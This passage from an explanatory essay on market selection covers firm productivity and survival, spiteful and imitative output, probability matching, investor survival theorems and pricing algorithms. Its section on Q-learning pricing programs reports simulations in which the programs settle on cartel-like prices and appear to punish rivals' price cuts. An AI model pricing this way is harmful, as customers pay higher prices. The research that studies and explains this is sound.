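The second row is the fairer comparison, since a plant that buys in half-finished parts will have a high output per hour without being better run. It still shows a gap of about 70 per cent, which has widened slightly over 34 years. The ratio on this measure also varies by industry, and in 2021 it was 1.8 for drinks and 1.3 for vehicle bodies and trailers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released* (2025) announced figures for shops, which end in 2017.

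Some of the gap arises because statisticians measure output by revenue. A baker who makes 100 loaves a day and sells them at £1.80 takes £180. One who makes 80 and sells them at £2.50 takes £200, and so appears more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. Physically more efficient producers tended to charge less, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more.

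They found that survival depends on demand as well as technical efficiency, so the market selects for profitability rather than productivity alone. The baker with 80 loaves may outlast the one with 100 because her shop is next to the station. Studies that measured productivity by revenue had mixed up the two influences and so underestimated both. This partly supports Alchian, since selection is stronger than the older figures suggested and acts on profit, as he said. But it weakens the inference from survival to efficient production.

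Whether efficient firms grow at the expense of the rest is a separate question. To answer it, economists split the growth of an industry's productivity into improvement within firms and the movement of workers between them. For example, two bakeries might start with half the workers each, one producing £20 an hour per worker and the other £30. A year later, each produces £2 an hour more per worker, and the more productive bakery employs 55 per cent of the workers. The average has risen from £25 to £27.50. Improvement within the bakeries accounts for £2 of the rise, and the movement of workers between them accounts for 50p, or 20 per cent. The "between" part measures selection among existing firms and corresponds to the covariance term in the Price equation.

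Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) made this calculation in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* for 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, mostly over 2000 to 2007. They also estimated the share of the variation in firms' sales growth that productivity could account for. The figures are for the median industry in each country.

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
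|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Productivity growth due to shifts between firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Variation in sales growth linked to productivity | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

Nearly all the productivity growth took place inside firms. Selection was no stronger in the UK and the US, which have freer markets, than in France. It also showed no consistent pattern by industry. Shifts between firms contributed 57 per cent of productivity growth in French textiles but had a negative effect in textiles in the other three countries.

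In the data behind the last row of the table, sales responded to changes in a firm's productivity but hardly at all to its level. This damages the selection argument more than the low percentages do. When a firm's productivity rose by 10 per cent relative to its industry, its sales typically grew by about 2 per cent more that year, and then the effect ended. Under the replicator rule, a lasting advantage produces extra growth every year, but in these data a firm that stayed three times as productive as its neighbour grew hardly any faster.

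The 14 to 19 per cent may be too high, since a good year for sales also raises measured output per worker. Dosi and colleagues expect any such bias to exaggerate the role of productivity. However, they could not distinguish firms that closed from firms that merely dropped out of the records, so the study provides little evidence about selection through failure. Eight years is also short for a process that may take decades.

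In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues followed French firms from 1989 to 2004 and Italian firms from 1991 to 2004. More efficient firms earned more, and this advantage lasted, but neither efficiency nor profit had much to do with which firms grew. That contradicts the step in Nelson and Winter's theory where profits lead to expansion. Some owners may not want to expand. The owner of an efficient, profitable bakery, for example, may not want a second shop.

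The best evidence on failure in this report comes from new businesses, about half of which close within five years. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) used a survey that followed independent US firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in exit. Profitability had no significant effect.

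That last finding seems to conflict with Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, but the two may be compatible because a young firm's accounts are a poor guide to its prospects. Many new firms lose money while they build up a business, and they stay open because their owners have savings or their lenders are willing to wait. If so, survival in those years depends less on profit than Alchian supposed.

*Firm Exit and Financial Frictions* (Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez, 2026) fits a model to US Census data and estimates that the exit rate would fall from 9.3 to 5.0 per cent if firms had no obstacles to borrowing. In the model, nearly half of exits therefore result from financing problems rather than the merits of the business. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that people can be wrong to infer from a firm's closure that the business was a poor one.

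A firm's exit from the market can also be a sign of success. Fukao, Kim and Kwon, in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, found that many highly productive Japanese firms left the market through mergers between 1999 and 2020. The buyer may keep or lose the methods that made such a firm productive. They also found that the strength of selection varies over time. Improvement inside large firms drove productivity growth through the 2000s, but shifts between firms have mattered more since the 2010s.

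A firm's growth depends on more than its productivity. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found in Canadian tax records that firms' fixed assets grew fastest at intermediate levels of labour productivity and more slowly where productivity was low or high. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* finds that productivity rises with a firm's revenue up to the 90th percentile and then drops sharply among the very largest firms. Those firms stand out for methods that work well at scale, so a firm with a decent method that anybody can follow can outgrow one whose better method needs highly skilled staff.

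Markets may still select to some extent. *The Micro and Macro Productivity of Nations* (Ayerst, Nguyen and Restuccia, 2025) reports that productivity varies more between firms in less developed countries, where policies and other obstacles distort competition more, mainly because those countries have more low-productivity firms. We would expect this if competition elsewhere removes some of the worst firms. Removing the worst firms is much easier than promoting the best, and there is better evidence that markets do it.

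### Which standards survive

The limits affect the three standards of near-optimality differently. The table assumes that each limit acts alone.

| Limit | Best tried | Best available |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variety, or a local peak | Holds | Fails unless the best option is among the candidates or within reach of small steps |
| A route that is too long | Holds for the variants reached so far | Fails, even with a single peak |
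| Poor copying | Fails if firms lose or miscopy what made the method work | Fails |
| Chance | Holds only for advantages well above 1/*N* | Fails for small advantages |
| Too little time | Holds only for large advantages in stable conditions | Fails |

It is doubtful that markets meet even the first standard, because the measured link between efficiency and growth is too weak for the best method in use to become the usual one. It is safer to claim that very bad methods tend to disappear. Training does better, because it copies exactly and can run for millions of steps under fixed conditions. A well-trained network may come close to the best available on its training examples, though there is seldom any proof that it has. Neither process guarantees the third standard, best for the purpose, because that also depends on what the score measures.

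## Why survivors need not be maximisers

The obstacles in the last section keep a good method from appearing or spreading. Even without them, the survivors could differ from maximisers, because what an owner maximises may not be what keeps her firm alive. She wants to take money out of the firm, but the firm lasts longer if the money stays in. Its survival may also depend on earning more than its rivals, rather than on the high profit she wants. And if every firm makes the same choice because it has the best odds, one bad year can ruin them all.

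### Firms that hold back cash

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) examines Friedman's claim in a model of a firm that fails when its capital reaches zero. The firm's earnings vary randomly around an average. The owner chooses among business plans that differ in average earnings and risk, and decides how much cash to take out for herself and her investors.

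They define profit as the expected value today of everything the owner takes out, with later payments discounted at the rate of interest. They considered defining it by earnings instead, but an owner who maximised earnings would never pay anyone anything. Apart from a technical condition, the main result needs three assumptions:

- Some plan with positive average earnings is available however much capital the firm has.
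- Every plan carries some risk.
- Returns diminish, so an extra pound of capital adds less to the highest average earnings than the interest on that pound.

Under these assumptions, the owner who maximises profit withdraws nothing while the firm's capital is below a critical level, and withdraws everything above that level, because beyond that point another pound in the firm is worth less to her than a pound withdrawn. Dutta and Radner prove that her firm is certain to fail eventually, and that the expected time to failure is finite however much capital it started with. Her withdrawals keep the firm's capital from rising above the critical level, so there is always some chance of a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it, and over unlimited time such a run is certain to occur.

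Suppose a bakery earns £30,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £50,000, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The critical level is about £147,000. With that much cash, the bakery's future payments are worth £300,000 to its owner, and it fails after 42 years on average.

A more cautious owner starts with the same cash but takes out a steady £20,000 a year, so £10,000 a year stays in the bakery on average. Her chance of never failing is

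1 − exp(−2 × average amount kept per year × starting cash ÷ variance of earnings)

or about 69 per cent. Her payments are worth only about £174,000, so she is giving up a lot of profit, but her bakery is far more likely to be open in a century's time.

A business that is certain to fail can still last a long time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the maximiser would keep £206,000 in the bakery, which would then last 186 years on average. When her cash has nearly run out, she picks the plan with the highest average earnings relative to their variance, as someone who cared only about survival would. She ignores risk and picks the plan with the highest average earnings only at the critical level.

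Dutta and Radner show that investors need not refuse to back firms that don't maximise. If investors can get £1.20 of value for each pound elsewhere, a bakery capable of producing £1.50 can match that and keep some of the remaining 30p as a reserve. Some firms will have this freedom if firms differ in how much they could return, or if none of the start-up money is sunk. Only firms that can barely pay the going return have to maximise.

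If new firms keep arriving, and some non-maximisers in each group can last forever while maximisers all eventually fail, the proportion of maximisers among all firms falls towards zero, though perhaps very slowly. Suppose ten maximising bakeries open each year and last 42 years on average, so about 420 of them are open at any time. If one non-maximising bakery that will last forever also opens each year, it will take about 420 years for these bakeries to equal the maximisers in number.

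The model also lets the number of firms grow without limit and leaves out competition for customers. Dutta and Radner mention preliminary work suggesting that such competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of maximisers. A firm with large cash reserves might also attract a takeover. Friedman's conclusion does hold if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund a firm that returns less than the maximum.

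The result shows that a firm's survival is poor evidence that its owner maximises profit, since a firm is more likely to survive if it holds back more cash than a maximiser would. This does not mean that maximisers are rare in real industries.

### Hurting a rival more than oneself

One of Alchian's runners could win even if everyone loafed, and could also win by tripping the others. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argued that a firm with market power, meaning that its output affects the price, can similarly give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals more. This makes the firm less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors. Schaffer called this behaviour "spiteful".

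Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same good and have no costs. The price is 120 minus their total output.

| Output of A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each firm makes 40 units, neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If A raises its output to 60, its profit falls by 400 but B's falls by 800, so A earns more than B. B would then maximise its own profit by cutting its output to 30, but that would widen the gap between them. To match A's profit, B has to make 60 units too, and then neither firm earns anything.

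We can see why 60 is special by writing out the gap between the two profits:

A's profit − B's profit = (120*a* − *a*²) − (120*b* − *b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the outputs. B's output appears only in the second bracket, so A makes the gap as large as possible by producing 60 units whatever B does. A firm that survives by being ahead of its rival will therefore behave as if it were maximising the gap.

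Whether spite pays depends on how much profit a firm needs to survive. If any profit is enough, as in Alchian's account, both firms survive when A makes 60 units and B makes 40. If each firm needs 1,000 to satisfy its lenders, B closes and A has the market to itself. A's 60 units then sell for 60 each and earn 3,600, the most a single seller can make. A patient maximiser might have planned this, so spite that lowers A's profit this year can raise it over a longer period.

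The comparison group also matters. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many duopolies, in which a firm must earn at least the economy-wide average in the long run. Spite is a bad strategy under that test, because two firms that fought each other down to a price of zero would fall far below the average. Two firms that made 30 units each would earn 1,800 apiece. Selection across the economy therefore favours pairs that restrict their output, at their customers' expense.

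The difference between Nash and competitive output almost disappears when many firms share a market. If 99 firms faced the same demand, each would make 1.20 units in the Nash equilibrium and 1.21 if competition drove the price to zero. Schaffer's objection is therefore strongest in markets with a few large firms.

### Copying the leader

Firms can reach the spiteful outcome without meaning to harm their rivals. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) studies firms that tend to copy whatever was most successful and occasionally experiment. In the long run, every firm makes the Walrasian output, which is the output that would maximise its profit if the firm could not affect the price.

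Suppose A and B start at 40 units each and A happens to try 50. The price falls to 30, and A earns 1,500 against B's 1,200, so B copies A. Both now earn 1,000. If one of them then tries 60, it earns 600 against the other's 500, and the other copies it. Both then produce 60 units, the price falls to zero, and neither makes a profit.

They also stay at 60 units each. If A goes back to 50, the price rises to 10 and A's profit rises from zero to 500. But B, still producing 60, earns 600, so A copies B and returns to 60, where it earns nothing. All firms receive the same price, so whenever the price is above cost, the firm that sells most earns most. Imitators see that high output goes with high profit, but they don't account for the effect of their own output on the price.

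The firms do badly, but their customers do very well. When each firm produces 60 units, the total gains from trade are 7,200, the most possible in this market, compared with 6,400 at the Nash equilibrium. Simple imitators therefore achieve 100 per cent allocative efficiency, the measure used in Gode and Sunder's experiment, while maximisers achieve 89 per cent.

However, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, show that a tiny difference in fixed costs can be enough to make the theory fail. Suppose three firms each make 40 units at a price of zero, and one of them receives a bonus of 50 a round. If that firm cuts its output to 39, the price rises to 1, and it earns 39 plus the bonus, or 89, while the others earn 40. The others see its higher earnings but don't know about the bonus, so they copy it. With such a cost difference, and fine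 enough steps between outputs, the industry no longer settles at the Walrasian output. Over time it passes through every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount.

Apesteguia and colleagues tested this with 45 students in groups of three, using the same demand and no costs. Each student could see the others' choices and earnings but did not know how the game calculated earnings. Over 60 rounds, average output was 34.1 units without the bonus and 34.7 when one member of the group received it, between the Nash output of 30 and the Walrasian output of 40. In both versions, the students' most common choice was 40 and their profits were about 40 per cent below the Nash level. Simulated imitators had earned over 35 per cent more with the bonus than without it, so the students cannot have been following the imitation rule exactly, although seeing rivals' results did push them towards fierce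 competition.

### When every copy faces the same risk

A choice that is best for each individual can also be disastrous for a group whose members never compete. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) restates a 2011 result by Brennan and Lo that explains why the ideal lineage in Lo and Zhao's simulations was split 60/40. As in those simulations, one of two actions succeeds in each generation for every copy that chose it, and the copies that chose the other action leave no offspring. Suppose action A succeeds in 80 per cent of generations and action B in the rest, and each successful copy leaves two offspring.

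Let *f* be the fraction of the lineage that chooses A. The lineage's size is multiplied by 2*f* when A succeeds and by 2(1 − *f*) when B does. Its size after many generations is the product of all these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many generations the average logarithm settles at its expected value:

expected log growth = 0.8 log(2*f*) + 0.2 log(2(1 − *f*))

The slope of this expression is 0.8/*f* − 0.2/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* is 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest when 80 per cent of its members choose A and 20 per cent choose B. This is called probability matching, because the split matches how often each action succeeds.

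| Fraction choosing A | Chance that a copy succeeds | Average growth factor | Typical growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.60 | 0 |

The last column converts the expected log growth back into a factor per generation. An individual copy in the 80/20 lineage succeeds 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but it would succeed 80 per cent of the time if it always chose A. If every copy did so, however, the whole lineage would die the first time B succeeded. Even with 1 per cent choosing B, the lineage shrinks in the long run, because each success for B cuts it to a fiftieth of its size.

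The average growth factor still rises until A is chosen 100 per cent of the time, because an average does not show the risk of extinction. After ten generations, a lineage that always chooses A has an 11 per cent chance of being 1,024 times its original size and an 89 per cent chance of being extinct, which averages to about 110 times its original size. The 80/20 lineage grows about sevenfold if A succeeds in eight of the ten generations, and it never dies out. Gamblers know probability matching as the Kelly rule, under which they divide their money between outcomes in proportion to the probability of each.

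The result depends on the copies sharing the risk. If the successful action were determined independently for each copy, about 80 per cent of those choosing A would succeed in every generation, and the lineage would grow fastest if they all chose A. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if the copies share the risk in only half of the generations, the lineage grows fastest when 88 per cent of them choose A.

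It also depends on how severe failure is. If unsuccessful copies left one offspring instead of none, the lineage would grow fastest with every copy choosing A. In this example, the lineage grows faster with some copies choosing B only if failures leave less than a quarter as many offspring as successes do. Shared risk therefore matters most where a wrong choice is close to fatal, as it might be for banks that have all bought the same asset. Brennan and colleagues apply the result to AI agents, whose copies may all face the same situation.

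Selection in this model favours a lineage that behaves as if it were maximising expected log growth, although a fifth of its members choose B, the action less likely to succeed. An observer who watched only one of those members would think it had made a mistake.

### Three rules in one market

A and B ended at 60 units each because of how they learned. If they followed other rules, the same market would settle elsewhere.

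| Rule | What a firm must know | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the more profitable firm | Both firms' outputs and profits | 60 | 0 |
| Choose the best reply to the rival's last output | The demand curve and the rival's output | 40 | 1,600 |
| Continue a change that raised profit, and reverse one that lowered it | Its own outputs and profits | 30 | 1,800 |

Firms using the rule in the bottom row need the least information and earn the most, provided that both follow it and move at the same time. If both cut their output from 40 to 39, the price rises to 42 and each firm's profit rises to 1,638, so they keep cutting. At 30 units each they earn 1,800. If they go on to 29, profit falls to 1,798 and both turn back. They have reached a cartel's best outcome without making an agreement or understanding the market. If they took turns instead, a firm that cut from 40 to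 39 would see its profit fall to 1,599, reverse the change, and stay near the Nash output.

People may also learn to collude without optimising. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports a market game that ran for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, while earlier experiments had lasted about 50 rounds. In the first 50 rounds the players competed fiercely, as the imitation theory predicts. After about 100 rounds output began to fall. It dropped below the Nash level and ended close to the cartel level in groups of two, and well on the way to it in groups of three. The players' choices suggest that they stopped copying the most profitable player and instead mixed matching the others' output with continuing changes that had raised their own profits. They never seemed to work out which output would earn them the most given what the others produced.

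This outcome depends on having very few rivals. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *From imitation to collusion* lists a 2016 study by Oechssler and others, which found the same result in groups of two, but no group of four settled permanently at cartel-like levels. Cartel-like behaviour is also easy to exploit. If A stays at 30 units, B can make 45 and earn 2,025 while A earns 1,350. A test based on relative profit would then remove A.

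### Pricing programs that ignore their rivals

Much of the research on prices set by software uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices that all firms charged last time. After each round, it moves its estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of its new position. It often tries prices at random at first, but later charges whichever price has the highest estimate. It has no model of demand or of what its rivals are trying to do.

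In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported simulations in which pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its price alone. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This looked like a cartel punishing a member for undercutting the others, although nobody had designed the programs to collude.

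Pricing programs can reach high prices in a simpler way. Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 50 if both charge the high price and 40 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 70 and the more expensive one 20. Each shop uses a program that estimates what each price earns, and every estimate starts at zero. If both programs happen to charge the high price whenever they experiment, their estimates for that price rise above zero, while their estimates for the low price stay at zero. When the experiments stop, both keep charging the high price, because neither has tried undercutting the other, which would earn it 70.

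*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that this can happen with any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and calculates a minimum probability for it. The same proof works for the competitive price, where both shops get stuck if they happen to try only the low price. Chance during the experiments decides which price prevails, so a high price that lasts is not evidence that it was the best reply to anything.

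Programs can also go wrong by ignoring their rivals' prices when they estimate demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two sellers who each faced this demand:

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price + noise

The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. Each seller fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, charges the price that looks best, and adds a small random change to keep learning. If the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together, a seller that raises its price by 1 sees its sales fall by only 0.6, because its rival's price has risen too. Each seller then underestimates how sensitive customers are to price and calculates a best price of 2.5 ÷ 1.2, or 2.08, so this statistical error would lead both to the cartel price. If the prices vary independently, each seller sees the true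 fall of 1 and moves towards 1.56.

When Wu and Zeevi's sellers experimented too little, runs of the same simulation ended anywhere from near the competitive price to near the cartel price. When the sellers kept experimenting at a steady rate, prices settled around the competitive level, but the constant random changes cost them revenue. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also finds high prices in simple systems of this kind, without threats or punishment.

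Using algorithms to set prices does not by itself lead to high prices. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes families of pricing algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome. They are called no-regret algorithms because, over time, they earn about as much as the best single price chosen in hindsight would have earned. An algorithm that never finds out what undercutting would earn has no such guarantee.

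### Collusion or faulty learning

Researchers disagree about whether to call these high prices collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when they reward each other for keeping prices high and punish departures. In 2023 Calvano and colleagues similarly distinguished "genuine" collusion, which rests on such a scheme, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have failed to discover that they could profit by undercutting. Chica and colleagues class their two-shop lock-in as spurious, but they also show that some learned tables lead to punishment, which can be an equilibrium if firms care enough about future profits.

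The main evidence for genuine collusion is that programs cut their prices after a rival does, then raise them again. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) tested this by making one program raise its price for a while and holding the other's price fixed. Neither program had undercut the other, so there was nothing to punish. Yet the first program afterwards dropped its price below the original level. This suggests that the programs may have learned a habitual path back to their usual price after any disturbance, which can look like punishment.

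High prices also tend to disappear when the conditions of training change. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which prices fell to competitive levels once the programs met opponents they had not trained with. Other researchers have found that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude. A cartel with a working threat of punishment should survive a new member better than this, so faulty learning seems the better explanation for many, though probably not all, of the simulated results.

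Customers pay the same high price in either case, but the cause affects what regulators can do. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, and neither case involves one. Requiring sellers to keep testing lower prices would correct a failure to learn, but might do little against programs that had learned to punish price cuts.

It is also unclear how well the simulations apply to real shops. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. There is better evidence that pricing software of some kind raises prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not when only one did. That pattern is consistent with either explanation.

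Competition between algorithms might in time remove the faulty ones. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller that takes account of its rival's price learns the true demand and earns more than one that does not. Each seller therefore does best to use the better model, whatever the other does, and the price falls to the competitive level. By contrast, in Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), two owners choose how much their Q-learning programs experiment, and in every equilibrium both earn more than they would under ordinary competition. Conjeaud's owners can adjust only how much their programs experiment, while Wu and Zeevi's sellers can also choose a program that tracks the rival's prices. Whether competition corrects a bad learning rule thus depends on whether a better rule is available.

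## Whether surviving investors must hold correct beliefs

Investors who disagree about the future can bet against each other, and over many bets the worse forecaster should lose money to the better one. In 1964 the economist Paul Cootner argued that traders who forecast stock prices better than average would therefore grow richer and their forecasts would carry more weight, bringing prices closer to true values. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the research on this idea, which economists call the market selection hypothesis. The hypothesis is both that investors with wrong beliefs lose their wealth and that prices come to reflect the truth.

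### How a wrong belief loses money

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Before each toss, traders can buy tickets that pay £1 on heads and tickets that pay £1 on tails, which economists call Arrow securities. Trader A correctly believes that the chance of heads is 60 per cent, and trader B believes it is 50 per cent. Each divides all her money between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to the chances she assigns, which maximises the expected log growth of her wealth if her beliefs are right.

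The price of a heads ticket is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If A and B start with equal amounts, it is 55p. When the coin lands heads, A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm is

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.020

which is the KL divergence of B's beliefs from the true chances. At that rate, B's wealth relative to A's halves about every 34 rounds, and the price of a heads ticket moves towards 60p.

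The traders' shares of the wealth change by Bayes' rule, like those of the forecasters who bet on rain. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that the price therefore always equals a Bayesian's prediction. In the long run, then, the price is only as accurate as the best trader. If A left and the remaining belief closest to the truth were 55 per cent, the price would settle at the wrong value, 55p.

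However, a trader's beliefs affect her wealth only through the stakes she chooses. A trader who always puts 60 per cent of her money on heads because six is her lucky number does exactly as well as A. So even perfect selection produces only investors who bet as if they knew the chances.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Real investors also decide how much to spend, and few of them stake their money by that formula. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who plan their spending over the whole future. He proved that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, every trader who survives has correct beliefs. In 2006 Blume and Easley extended the result to a much wider class of economies. The version in *The Market Organism* assumes that:

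- Markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome separately.
- The economy's total income stays between fixed limits.
- No trader rules out anything that can happen.
- Traders dislike risk, and an extra pound becomes worth more and more to them, without limit, as their spending approaches zero.

The proof compares what an extra pound of spending is worth to each trader, known as her marginal utility. Everyone faces the same prices, so after *t* rounds

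B's marginal utility ÷ A's marginal utility = constant × (A's discount factor ÷ B's)ᵗ × (probability A gave to the history so far ÷ probability B gave to it)

A discount factor measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values spending in the next round at 95 per cent of the same spending now. If A and B are equally patient and only A's beliefs are correct, the last ratio grows without limit. A's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because A cannot spend more than the whole economy produces. B's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's spending falls to zero. The argument does not depend on the exact shape of anyone's utility function, so the traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

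If the traders differ in patience, the same reasoning gives each of them a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − KL divergence of beliefs from the truth

A trader vanishes, meaning her spending shrinks towards zero, if another trader has a higher index. Greater patience can therefore make up for mistaken beliefs.

| | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | KL divergence | Survival index |
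|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (believes 60%) | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| B (believes 50%) | 0.97 | −0.0305 | 0.0201 | −0.0506 |

Here B survives and A vanishes, although A is right about the coin and B is wrong. B survives because she spends a smaller share of her wealth than A does, not because she knows more. The margin is narrow, since she would have vanished with a discount factor of 0.969. The price of a heads ticket ends at 50p.

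If several traders tie for the highest index, prices may never settle. Wealth swings between the traders with the most extreme beliefs, and the price repeatedly comes close to each of those beliefs. When there are more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the group can vanish even though her index is as high as anyone's.

Results for traders who learn are less secure. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's 2006 theorems, which covered traders who learn and differ in patience. The index for traders with fixed beliefs has a separate proof that needs little more than the law of large numbers. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) derived an index and largely confirmed the hypothesis for another kind of complete market with learning.

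### When the better-informed investor loses

In 1992, before these theorems, Blume and Easley reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise expected log growth end up with all the wealth. Sandroni notes that if nobody maximises expected log growth, the winners need not be the most accurate forecasters.

Suppose A still knows that the chance of heads is 60 per cent, but cares little about risk and stakes 75 per cent of her money on heads and the rest on tails. B believes the chance is 50 per cent and stakes half on each. If B has nearly all the wealth, a heads ticket costs about 50p, so A's wealth grows by half when the coin lands heads and falls by half when it lands tails. Her wealth grows by 10 per cent a round on average, but it typically shrinks, because a gain of half followed by a loss of half leaves her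 with 75p in the pound. Her wealth relative to B's typically halves about every 20 rounds.

The later theorems avoid this problem because their traders also choose how much to save. Someone who cares little about risk and sees good odds will save more to exploit them, and with complete markets and equal patience the extra saving is enough to keep her in the market. The 1992 result is the better guide when traders don't choose their saving rate, as might be the case for a fund whose rules set its yearly payout.

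Incomplete markets cause a different failure. Suppose traders can buy only shares in one orchard. Everyone then earns the same return per pound, so A gains nothing from forecasting the harvest better than B. If A saves 90 per cent of her wealth each round, and B saves 95 per cent because she expects enormous harvests, B's wealth relative to A's doubles about every 13 rounds. A is not making a mistake by saving less, because, according to Blume and Easley, optimists can push the share price so high that it makes sense for a well-informed trader to spend more now. In a complete market, A could have sold B tickets that paid out only after an enormous harvest, and kept the money when the harvest was ordinary.

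Real-world assets do not cover every possible outcome, so this exception may well matter more than the rule. Blume and Easley say that economists do not understand well how market structure relates to selection.

### Noise traders

Economists call investors who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information "noise traders". *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) presents a model in which such traders earn higher average returns than rational ones. Nobody can predict how the noise traders' mood will change, so betting against them is risky even for someone who knows an asset's true value. Rational traders therefore hold back, and prices can stay far from true values.

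Blume and Easley object that high average returns do not guarantee survival, as A's bets on heads showed. But in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found that noise traders who misjudge risk can end up with most of the wealth, with a probability close to one.

An example shows how a mistake about risk can help. Suppose shares return 6 per cent a year more than cash on average, and the variance of their return is 0.04. An investor who keeps a fraction *f* of her wealth in shares can expect it to grow, relative to cash, by about

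0.06*f* − ½ × 0.04*f*²

a year. This is typical growth, which takes account of the damage that volatility does. A cautious investor who knows the true figures might put half her wealth in shares, for growth of 2.5 per cent. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is only 0.02 would put all of it in shares, for growth of 4 per cent. She takes more risk than she would choose if she knew the facts, but that brings her closer to the holding that makes wealth grow fastest, which is larger still.

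The 1991 model's weakness is that its noise traders do not affect prices. If they came to own most of the market, their demand would presumably drive up share prices and reduce the extra return their survival depends on. Blume and Easley add that rational traders might then be able to exploit them. The model therefore applies better to a mistaken minority in a large market than to the long run in which that minority takes over.

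### Survival and accurate prices

Cootner expected prices to improve as bad forecasters lost their money. But Kogan, Ross and colleagues argue in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that survival and price impact are independent, and that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even if they do not survive in the long run.

In the betting market, a small group can have a large effect on prices. Suppose traders with 99 per cent of the wealth put the chance of a crash at 0.1 per cent, and the rest put it at 10 per cent. A ticket that pays £1 after a crash then costs about 0.2p, twice what it would cost without the pessimists. In this simple market the pessimists' influence would disappear along with their wealth, but they could distort the price of insurance against rare events long after they had become too poor to have much effect on most other prices.

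Selection can also make prices worse. Suppose the earlier coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time, is traded by B, who believes the chance of heads is 50 per cent, and C, who believes it is 70. If they are equally rich, a heads ticket costs 60p, which is the correct price even though both are wrong. But B is slightly closer to the truth by KL divergence, at 0.0201 against C's 0.0226. C's wealth relative to B's therefore halves about every 280 rounds, and the price drifts from 60p down to 50p. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it gained from opposite errors cancelling out. This does not happen in its model, because some traders base their beliefs partly on the market consensus.

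### How long selection takes

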